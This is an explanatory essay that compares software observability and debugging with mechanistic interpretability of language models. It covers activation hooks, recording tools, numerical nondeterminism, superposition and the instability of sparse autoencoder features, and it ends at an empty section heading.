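# Software observability as an analogy for inspecting neural network internals

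## What observability means in software, and what a language model exposes

In software engineering, observability is how well engineers can work out a running system's internal state from the data it emits. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that attempts something comparable for neural networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines it as understanding a model by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Its researchers have taken a good deal of their vocabulary from software engineers, and they build debuggers, tracers and observability interfaces. One of the review's authors listed his affiliation as the research arm of Datadog, which sells observability software.

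An engineer who debugs an ordinary program relies on the names of its parts, which somebody chose to record what each part was for. Training a language model adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody assigns a function to any of them. Debugging software and inspecting a neural network are quite similar in places, but the comparison is limited by how much debugging depends on parts whose meaning somebody specified, and by what could replace that specification in a trained network.

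### Kálmán's definition

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Rudolf E. Kálmán coined it in 1960 to describe whether a system's internal state can be inferred from its sensor readings, which depends on both the system and the sensors.

Take a cart that rolls along a track at constant speed. Its state is two numbers, position $p$ and velocity $v$. Every second the position grows by the velocity, and the velocity stays as it was:

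$$\begin{pmatrix} p_{t+1}\\ v_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix} p_t\\ v_t\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If a cart's only sensor reads position, the first reading is $p$ and the next is $p+v$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the velocity, so two readings recover the whole state. If the sensor is a speedometer instead, every reading is $v$. A cart that started at the depot and one that started 500 metres down the line produce identical data if they roll at the same speed, so no analysis of the readings can tell them apart.

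Kálmán's theory gives a mechanical test for this. The row $C$ represents the sensor, and is $(1\;\,0)$ for position and $(0\;\,1)$ for velocity. The engineer stacks $C$ on top of $CA$ (continuing down to $CA^{n-1}$ for $n$ state variables) and counts the independent rows. This count is called the rank, and the engineer can recover the full state exactly when it equals the number of state variables.

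$$\text{position sensor: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{rank } 2\qquad\qquad \text{speedometer: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{rank } 1$$

The test determines only whether the numbers can be recovered. The engineer assigned their meanings beforehand by writing a model with one variable for position and another for velocity.

### Logs, metrics, traces and the unforeseen question

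People who run large web services adopted the word and loosened its meaning. The fullest statement of their version is O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Charity Majors, co-founder of the tool company Honeycomb, and two colleagues. Majors and her colleagues call a system observable to the extent that engineers can understand and explain any state it gets into, "no matter how novel or bizarre", without shipping new code. If engineers first have to add code to record another quantity, release it, and wait for the fault to happen again, the system was observable only for questions someone had anticipated.

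Telemetry is the data that a running system emits, and it usually takes one of three forms. A log is a series of time-stamped entries, one for each event ("payment declined, card expired"). A metric is a number sampled over time, such as requests per second or free disk space. A trace follows one user's request through all the programs that handle it. Each program records its part of the work as a span, which has a start and an end, and passes an identifier to the next program. The spans can then be assembled into a tree that shows which step triggered which.

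Monitoring means watching quantities chosen in advance and raising an alert when they leave an expected range. It works well for failures that somebody has seen or imagined, like a disk filling up. In Honeycomb's short manifesto *Observability*, Majors argues that it does nothing for the rest. She says monitoring deals with "known-unknowns" and observability with "unknown-unknowns". Much of the difference comes from what data engineers discard. A metric that averages response times over a minute doesn't record which user, server and app version each request involved, and nobody can recover that information later. Metrics tools also cope badly with fields that take millions of different values, such as user IDs, and these are the fields an investigator most wants to search by. The O'Reilly chapter recommends storing one wide record per event, with hundreds or even thousands of labelled fields,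 and letting engineers query any combination of them afterwards.

Many vendors instead treat observability as another name for telemetry and sell logs, metrics and traces as its "three pillars". Majors and her co-authors reject that usage, though they concede that they are vendors too. By March 2024, in *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?*, Majors (2024) said she was done with the argument and settled for calling observability a property of complex systems, like reliability. The distinction between observability and telemetry is still worth keeping, but it has a limit, because Majors's manifesto also tells engineers to build the recording into their code as they write it. Even unforeseen questions are therefore answered from fields that someone chose and labelled in advance.

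### A slow checkout

In a hypothetical incident, an alert goes off at an online shop because the slowest 5% of checkouts now take more than two seconds. This is monitoring, because someone had guessed that checkouts might become slow and had set a threshold.

The engineer on duty pulls up the past hour's checkout events and compares the slow ones with the fast ones. Neither browser nor region makes a difference. Then she splits them by payment method and finds that nearly all the slow checkouts used a gift card for part of the payment. There is no dashboard for gift cards, because nobody had expected to need one. She opens the trace of a single slow request, which took 4.2 seconds: 0.1 in the cart service, 0.3 in the payment service and 3.8 in the gift-card service. One database query took 3.7 seconds of that last span. It looks for the row whose `card_code` matches the code the customer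 typed, and the database is reading all nine million rows to find it, because an update the week before deleted the index on that column. She restores the index, the query drops to a few milliseconds, and the alert clears. She then adds a test that fails if the index disappears again.

She didn't have to work out what the gift-card service was or what `card_code` held, because programmers had named them and, in this case, the names were accurate. She also knew that finding one row by its code should be nearly instant, so 3.7 seconds was a fault.

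The traditional tool for finding a fault inside a single program is the debugger, which lets an engineer pause the program while it is running and inspect it. The engineer sets a breakpoint on a line of code, and the program stops when it reaches that line. She can then read the value of any variable, change it to see what happens, or advance one line at a time. The O'Reilly authors remark that engineers lost the ability to step through their code this way once they had split their applications into many services on many machines.

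A processor works on bytes at numbered addresses and does not use variable names. When a compiler translates source code into machine instructions, it can also write out a symbol table, a file that connects those addresses with the programmer's names and types. With that table, the debugger can print `order_total = 59.90`. Without it, an engineer can still use the breakpoint and read every bit of memory, but she sees eight bytes at some address and has to work out from their use that they are a price. Software companies often leave the table out of the programs they sell, which is one reason reverse engineering is a specialised trade.

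### The parts of a language model

A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of a given text. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The components in each layer take a token's vector as input and add their output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it is the main channel through which early layers affect later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

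Two sorts of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head working at one token gives weights to the tokens up to that point and adds in a mixture of what it finds there. This is how a name from the start of a paragraph can affect a prediction at the end. The other sort is the MLP, or feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, write its effect in a form that makes the neurons easy to see (leaving out some rescaling):

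$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector before the MLP and $\tilde{x}$ is the vector after it. Neuron $i$ has two lists of numbers, $k_i$ and $v_i$. The model measures how well $x$ matches $k_i$, puts the result through a simple function $f$ to get $m_i$, and adds $m_i$ times $v_i$ to the stream. The lists $k_i$ and $v_i$ are weights, which training fixed and which are the same for every input. The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which changes with every token. In software terms, the weights correspond roughly to the program and the activations to its memory while it runs.

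A language model can have thousands of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *LM Transparency Tool* (2024), a paper on one of the inspection tools. GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 307 million activations from the neurons alone. The founders of the research lab Transluce describe the result as "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers".

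Anyone who holds a model's weights can read all of these numbers, while customers of a company that keeps its weights private generally get little beyond the output. Full access trivially passes Kálmán's test, since a sensor on every state variable leaves nothing to infer, and no web service exposes nearly as much of its state. But it does not satisfy the part of the software definition about understanding and explaining the state, because the model has no symbol table to label the numbers.

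Researchers would therefore like to divide the activations into features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah gives the easy definition of a feature as a meaningful property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, and the more strongly the pattern is present, the more strongly the network represents the property. Olah finds this definition unsatisfying because it excludes features that humans don't understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, still calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive".

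Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties rather than to one feature. How many is now in dispute. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that much of this apparent mixing of meanings comes from poor labelling. His example was a neuron in an image model that fires for animal faces and the fronts of cars, which he now interprets as a detector of pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he had been able to interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and the technical paper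 behind the claim had yet to appear. Researchers usually work around polysemantic neurons by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a large dictionary. They hope each latent will correspond to one feature.

Two kinds of experiment are common in this work. In an ablation, the researcher sets a component to zero ($m_i = 0$ in the formula above) or to its average value, then reruns the model to see what changes. In steering, the researcher raises or lowers chosen activations during the run to push the output in some direction. Both resemble overwriting a variable at a breakpoint, except that the researcher may only be guessing what the variable holds.

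### How the vocabulary crossed over

Language-model researchers have borrowed ideas from software debugging since at least April 2022, when Geva and colleagues released LM-Debugger, an "interactive debugger tool" for following and altering a single GPT-2 prediction. In June of that year, an essay by Olah compared studying neural networks to reverse engineering a compiled program and listed parallels between them. The engineer Olah had in mind works without variable names, which is harder than ordinary debugging.

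OpenAI followed on 12 March 2024 with *Transformer Debugger* (2024), a tool for finding out why a small language model produces one token and not another. InfoQ (2024) quoted Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, recommending it as a quick way to find circuits by hand. Circuits are groups of components that together produce some behaviour.

The word "observability" itself appeared in work on model internals in October 2024, when Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They released machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and mentioned "our observability interface" among the descriptions' uses. Steinhardt told an audience that December, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, that the interface is called Monitor, although Majors had spent years distinguishing observability from monitoring.

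In May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced tracing, with graphs that "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took to reach an output. The vocabulary has since spread to commercial products. Goodfire announced a "model design environment" in February 2026 and listed monitoring in production among its uses. In March the software company Dataiku released Kiji Inspector, which applies a sparse autoencoder to business agents in real time, according to Daily Tribune's *Dataiku brings transparency to enterprise* (2026). In April Goodfire released Silico, a tool for looking inside a model and adjusting it during training, which MIT Technology Review covered under the headline *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026). Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, now hosts a Circuit Tracer and an "interp-engine".

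A product's name is weak evidence of what the product can do, and some builders acknowledge that their tools do less than the names suggest. In an essay written after OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, Goodfire wrote that the field still needs, among other things, "tooling analogous to stack traces and debugger insight into runtime variables". A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when a program failed, and programmers routinely get one. Goodfire wanted an equivalent for individual runs of a model, and wrote that current methods were limited to aggregate behaviour.

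## Recording a network's activity

Software emits telemetry because programmers add instrumentation, which is code that records what the program does as it runs. The shop's engineer could see a span for the gift-card service because somebody had written code to start and end that span. A language model returns scores for the next token, and the software running it normally discards the intermediate results. Researchers therefore add the instrumentation themselves after training, which they can do without changing the weights.

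### From hook to stored tensor

Researchers usually record a network's activity with a hook, a function that runs whenever the calculation reaches a chosen point. Most open models run on PyTorch, a programming library that represents a network as nested modules, such as a layer, the MLP inside it, and a matrix inside the MLP. A researcher can attach a hook to any module and then start a forward pass, which runs the network once on its input from the first layer to the last. When the pass reaches the hooked module, the hook receives the module's output as a tensor, a grid of numbers with one axis for the prompt, one for the token and one for the position within the token's vector. The hook copies the tensor to memory or disk, and the pass continues.

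The code for this is short. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a few dozen lines that hook layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and save the last token's vector to a file. The researcher can then query it like any other array, for example by looking for the largest entries or subtracting one prompt's vector from another's. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a recording tool that sends the tensors to a database, each with its request and token range attached. An analyst can search them there much as the engineer searched her checkout events.

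Hooks can also change a network's activity. If the hook function returns an altered tensor, the rest of the pass uses the altered values. Researchers carry out ablation and steering this way. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one MLP (numbers 394, 5,490 and 8,929) to 10 at the last token. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

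### The recording libraries

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library that places named hook points throughout a network. Its guide, *The Hook System*, describes two main commands. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs a prompt and returns a dictionary of the activations at all of those points or a chosen subset. For example, the entry `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` holds the residual stream after block 5. The name identifies where the activations were recorded but not what they represent. The second command, `run_with_hooks`, applies an edit for a single pass and then removes it.

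For years TransformerLens used its own reimplementation of each model, so its users were instrumenting a rewritten copy of the program. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the maintainer, Larson (2026), calls any divergence between the copy and the original "a latent source of bugs". Since April 2026 the library has wrapped the original code instead, and it covers 48 architectures.

NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, lets users read and edit a network's activations with ordinary PyTorch code. It can also send experiments to a shared service that keeps large open models loaded, which helps researchers who lack suitable hardware.

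Companies that run models for many users rely on serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which are harder to instrument. These engines merge requests from different users into shared batches. They also use CUDA graphs, sequences of operations that the graphics processor (GPU) replays without returning to the Python code. An ordinary hook is Python code, so it doesn't run during a replay. The listing for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore has to turn CUDA graphs off.

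Several plug-ins now deal with this. IBM's vLLM Hook, documented in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), builds the recording into the CUDA graphs. It reads hidden states (the residual stream between layers) and the queries and keys from which attention heads compute their weights, and it can also steer the model. *vLLM-Lens*, from a UK government code repository, reads and steers only the residual stream, but its developers ran it on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. In their tests, on a computing cluster they had tuned it for, it ran about 20% slower than vLLM without recording and 45 times faster than TransformerLens.

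Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released in August 2026, also runs on vLLM by default. It reads and writes at 34 standard points that keep the same names across architectures. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) claims more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard library on one large model. Lin, who developed the tool, also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools. A strange activation may therefore come from a fault in the recording tool.

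### The size of a full recording

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons in each. Recording every neuron at the usual two bytes per number takes

$$32\times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752\ \text{values per token},\qquad 458{,}752\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 0.92\ \text{MB per token}.$$

A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 0.92 GB of recorded data. The text itself is roughly 4 kB, so the recording is over 200,000 times larger than the text, even though it omits the residual stream and the attention heads. A service that handled a million such conversations a day would produce more than 900 terabytes of recordings daily.

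In practice researchers record much less. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes saving the activations of a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, across three billion tokens of text. Even that came to about 33 terabytes after compression. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines would take about six hours.

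Web services have a milder version of the same problem and solve it by sampling. Some decide at random, when a request arrives, whether to keep its trace. Others wait until requests finish and keep the traces of the slow and failed ones. DMI-Lib takes a closely similar approach, in which the user first chooses which hook points to switch on. If data still arrives faster than the link out of the GPU can carry it, the tool either makes the model wait or stops recording some requests. It can skip the newest requests or keep recording those that match a pattern. In a deliberately overloaded test, Yu and colleagues found that leaving some requests unrecorded cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

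### Rerunning the input

A web service's discarded trace usually can't be recovered, because the request depended on the database's contents, the time and the load on other services at that moment. Record-and-replay debuggers can reproduce a program's run, but only if they logged all those outside influences during the run.

A forward pass depends only on the weights and the tokens. The transcript already contains the results of any tool calls and of the random sampling of each token. An engineer can therefore keep the 4 kB of text, delete the 0.92 GB of activations and recompute them when somebody has a question. Goodfire worked this way with Kimi, passing finished text through the model. Processing finished text is also faster than generating it, because the model can process many tokens at once.

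The comparison with software observability is strongest here, and a network is easier to inspect than software in this respect. Majors's test was whether engineers can answer an unforeseen question without shipping new code. A researcher with the weights can rerun a month-old conversation, hook a layer that nobody recorded at the time, and get her answer after one forward pass. She has to write a few lines of code, but she doesn't have to change the model.

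A hook on every component passes Kálmán's test at once, because the sensor matrix $C$ is then the identity matrix. Even the hooks are unnecessary in principle. Let $W$ stand for the weights and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the tokens so far. Every activation at token $n$ is then some fixed function of them:

$$a_n = F_W(t_1,\dots,t_n)$$

Anyone who knows $W$ can compute $a_n$ from the transcript, so the transcript is a sufficient sensor reading. But Kálmán's test takes the system's equations as given, which here means knowing the weights. Without them, a customer of a closed model may be unable to compute any activation from the same transcript.

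For those who do have the weights, the remaining difficulty is meaning, because the model still has no symbol table.

### Closed weights and slow hooks

Closed weights restrict what researchers can study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers in 2024 and found that most studied models far weaker than the best available. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. The team suspected that engineering difficulty was part of the reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Tools such as vLLM-Lens have since lowered that barrier for open models, but they don't give researchers access to closed weights.

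Speed matters more in production than in research. Yu and colleagues placed seven hooks in every layer of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and ran batches of requests. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60% overhead, and NNsight added 54% to 71%. Their own tool, DMI-Lib, added only 0.4% to 6.8%, because it copies each tensor within the GPU's memory and moves it out in the background. The engines' built-in options are easier to set up but record less. *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers at ProjectDMX, reports that vLLM's built-in feature saves only hidden states, and only for prompt tokens.

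### When a replay comes out differently

The formula for $a_n$ assumes exact arithmetic, but GPUs round. Many models run in bfloat16, a two-byte format with so few digits that it has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the GPU adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding 1.0 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1.0 first, the result rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1.0 again.

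A serving engine batches each request with other users' requests, so the batch size depends on traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU routines divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the order of addition and can change the results. A change of hardware or software can also alter the results. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) reports that two runs of a current model in identical conditions can still give different results, but that this is uncommon.

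These tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues set models to always pick the most probable token, which should give the same text every time, and varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point, so the two runs produced different text from then on. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across twelve set-ups. With four-byte numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

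Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing only the batch size in bfloat16 moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt by about 1.3%. With 32-bit numbers, practically all the activations stayed identical to the last bit. Generated text was much less stable, and across three models in bfloat16, a quarter of the paired runs had diverged by the twentieth token. Khatri also trained probes, small classifiers that predict one property from the activations. Between runs, 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed when the prompt was the same, compared with 12.9% where the generated texts had diverged.

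Anyone who wants to replay a conversation should save its tokens and pass them back through the model, because asking the model to write the reply again may produce a different one. The recomputed activations will differ slightly from the originals, which probably matters little for most questions. Reproducing them exactly requires GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *DiFR* (2025) notes that such routines work when the model, software and device all stay the same, but that real services often mix several kinds of GPU.

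### Bugs that vanish under observation

A Heisenbug is a bug that disappears when a programmer attaches a debugger. Usually, two parts of the program race to update the same value, and the debugger slows one of them just enough that the updates happen in the right order. A forward pass has no such race. A read-only hook passes on the tensor it received, so the next layer does the same arithmetic on the same numbers however long the hook takes. Ko and colleagues call this kind of reading "passive programming", as opposed to active programming, which alters the model's internal states.

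Yu and colleagues tested whether hooks change the output of a small Qwen model running on vLLM. Hooks on the residual stream, the MLPs and the final scores left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it slightly in bfloat16, because they force the GPU to write intermediate values to memory in two bytes each. Without a hook, the GPU merges several steps and keeps those values at higher precision. Hooks could not capture attention weights, because the fast attention routines never store them as a tensor. The vLLM Hook plug-in instead saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights afterwards.

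On a shared server, timing can still affect the results indirectly. A slow hook delays requests, and the delay could change which requests share a batch and therefore how the sums round. The error would be about as small as the ones Khatri measured, and saving the tokens protects against it in the same way.

A forgotten edit can do more damage. In TransformerLens, hooks that a user attaches outside the temporary commands stay in place until she removes them, so an ablation from the morning can still be active in the afternoon and alter the activity she records.

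## Where the names of internal components come from

When a debugger prints `order_total = 59.90`, it reads the number from memory and the name from the symbol table. Researchers can use hooks to read the numbers in any part of a neural network. The main objection to calling interpretability tools debuggers is that the network has no symbol table with names for those numbers.

### Declarations and guesses

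The variable names in a debugger come from programmers, who decide what each variable will hold and write code that uses it that way. Nobody assigns jobs to individual neurons when a network is trained. A researcher labels a neuron after observing how it responds to some texts, so the label is a hypothesis about what the neuron does in general.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a basic difference between language models and ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. He repeats Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

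The difference matters most when something looks wrong. An order's total can't be negative, so if `order_total` holds −12, the engineer knows there is a fault and looks for it in the code. If a neuron labelled "gift cards" fires on a paragraph about a wedding, the model may have made a mistake, or the neuron may respond to presents in general and the label may be too narrow. A researcher has to rule out the second possibility before calling the firing an error. Some critics conclude that the debugging analogy fails here, and some researchers try to preserve it by assigning concepts to a network's units before training.

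### Olah's reverse engineer

Olah's 2022 essay contains a reply to this objection, which is that engineers already manage to understand programs without names. A security analyst who takes apart a piece of malware usually has no symbol table and no help from the people who wrote it. Olah matches the analyst's materials with those of an interpretability researcher:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
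|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters (weights) |
| Processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A statement like `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. Their meaning comes from how the rest of the program uses them, so an analyst can work it out by following that use. Olah also explains that the weights are worth studying because nobody could test a network on every possible input. The number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Analysts of large programs have the same problem and get around it by reading the code, which is a fairly short description of what the program does on all inputs. The weights are also a finite description of what the network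 does, if anyone can learn to read them.

An analyst has to decide which bytes belong to a variable before she can say what it means. This is fairly easy in ordinary programs because most bytes hold one thing, partly because programmers find such layouts easier to think about and partly because processors handle them efficiently. Olah thinks something similar often happens in networks. The activation function $f$ in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron a convenient place to represent a feature. When features don't line up with neurons, the network is much harder to interpret. Olah writes that a program consisting of one giant function might be hard to understand, but that a program whose memory doesn't divide into variables "seems terrifying".

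The reply shows that missing names don't by themselves prevent understanding, but a malware analyst is helped by the parts of a program's design that survive compilation. An instruction that multiplies decimals shows that its inputs are decimals, calls to the operating system have published meanings, and compilers arrange functions in standard ways. The analyst's reconstruction is also either right or wrong, because the original source code exists on somebody's computer, whereas a trained network has no original source code to check a label against.

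### Three features in two dimensions

A network's activations are hard to divide into variables, mainly because of superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found that some neurons in language models were easy to interpret, but the vast majority were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. His explanation is that mixing benefits the model by letting it learn more concepts than it has neurons.

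A network with only two neurons can store three features if it spaces them 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{French}=(1,\;0)\qquad \text{chess}=(-0.5,\;0.87)\qquad \text{tax}=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

For a French text about neither chess nor tax, the two activations are $(1, 0)$. A later layer can check for each feature by taking the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction. This gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, so if the layer sets negative results to zero, only French remains. But the second neuron is polysemantic, so a researcher who studies it alone will see its activation go up for chess and down for tax, which are unrelated.

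A French article about chess produces the sum of two directions, $(0.5, 0.87)$. The check gives 0.5 for both French and chess, half the full strength of each feature. If the article also covers tax, the three directions cancel out to $(0, 0)$ and the network loses all three features. This kind of storage therefore works only when few of the features are present at once. That is a reasonable assumption for language, since most texts contain very few of the possible features.

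The problem is harder for a researcher who doesn't know the three directions in advance. The activations $(0.5, 0.87)$ could come from French and chess each at strength 1, or from French and chess each at strength 2 with tax at strength 1, since both combinations add up to the same two numbers. Or the network might have a single feature for French chess writing that points in that direction. Even after recording the network's complete state, the researcher can't tell which description is correct.

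### How a unit gets its label

Sparse autoencoders are the most common way of making this division automatically. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $f$ of latents and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

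The function $\sigma$ prevents negative values and leaves most latents at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The autoencoder chooses between competing descriptions by preferring the one with fewer active latents. Given the three directions above, it would describe the French chess article with two active latents rather than three. With a spare latent, it would represent "French chess" as a single latent, because one is sparser than two, even if the network itself keeps the two features separate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training text, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without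 further assumptions.

The latents come out of training as numbered columns, so they need labels as much as neurons do. To label a unit, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the unit most, and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. They then test the description by giving it to a language model along with new passages and asking it to predict where the unit will fire. Transluce used an automated process of this general kind to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini passages that activated a latent to varying degrees, which helps avoid a description that fits only the extreme cases.

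The descriptions vary a lot in quality. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored the labels of about 32,000 latents, testing each label on 100 passages where its latent was active and 100 where it wasn't. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. A label about adverbs of frequency, such as "often", scored 0.94, while the label "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49.

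A good score means that the description predicts when the unit fires on text like the test passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that such a label may fail when the data change. The score also doesn't measure what the rest of the network does with the unit. Suppose someone watched one byte of the shop software's memory for a week and found that it was 1 whenever a customer used a voucher. The byte might record the voucher, or it might switch off the loyalty discount, which can't be combined with vouchers. Both explanations would fit the observations equally well.

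### Two dictionaries for one model

If autoencoders recovered the variables that a network really uses, two of them trained on the same network should agree. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random numbers they started from. Latents have no natural order, so an algorithm first paired each latent in one dictionary with a partner in the other, choosing the pairing that made the partners as similar as possible overall. The researchers counted a latent as shared if its partner had nearly the same direction, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

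On Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents, they shared only 30%. After seven more autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of the nine dictionaries still appeared in none of the others.

Some latents with high-scoring labels had no close match in the other dictionary. One latent was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865. The latent's closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Latents that appeared in more of the dictionaries tended to have better labels, but many that appeared in only one had good labels too.

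Some of this instability comes from the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each token. An older design that penalises the total activation gave more consistent results, and earlier studies using it with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. A latent that only one run finds may correspond to something real that the other runs missed, or it may reflect one of several arbitrary ways to divide up the activations. Comparing dictionaries can't easily distinguish these cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't count as a complete list of what the model uses.

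Leask and colleagues came to a similar view by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their main tests used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Researchers tested completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved. It usually improved when the smaller dictionary had no latent pointing in a similar direction. The larger dictionary had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close match in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information entirely, and larger dictionaries kept adding more.

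But larger dictionaries also combined things that smaller ones kept separate. To find out how often, the team trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, which described each latent as a mixture of about four simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words beginning with a capital E, among others, and one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for the latents. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that many latents aren't basic units, and that "French chess" is the sort of variable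 an autoencoder will create if it has enough latents.

A program's symbol table records the programmer's choices, such as whether she stored a price as a single number of cents or as separate euros and cents. A compiler therefore doesn't give the same program two symbol tables that agree on only 30% of the variables. For a network, the researcher makes that choice when she picks a dictionary size, and Leask and colleagues advise her to pick the size that suits the task. The dictionaries may also cover only a small fraction of the concepts in a model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

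### Readouts in ordinary words

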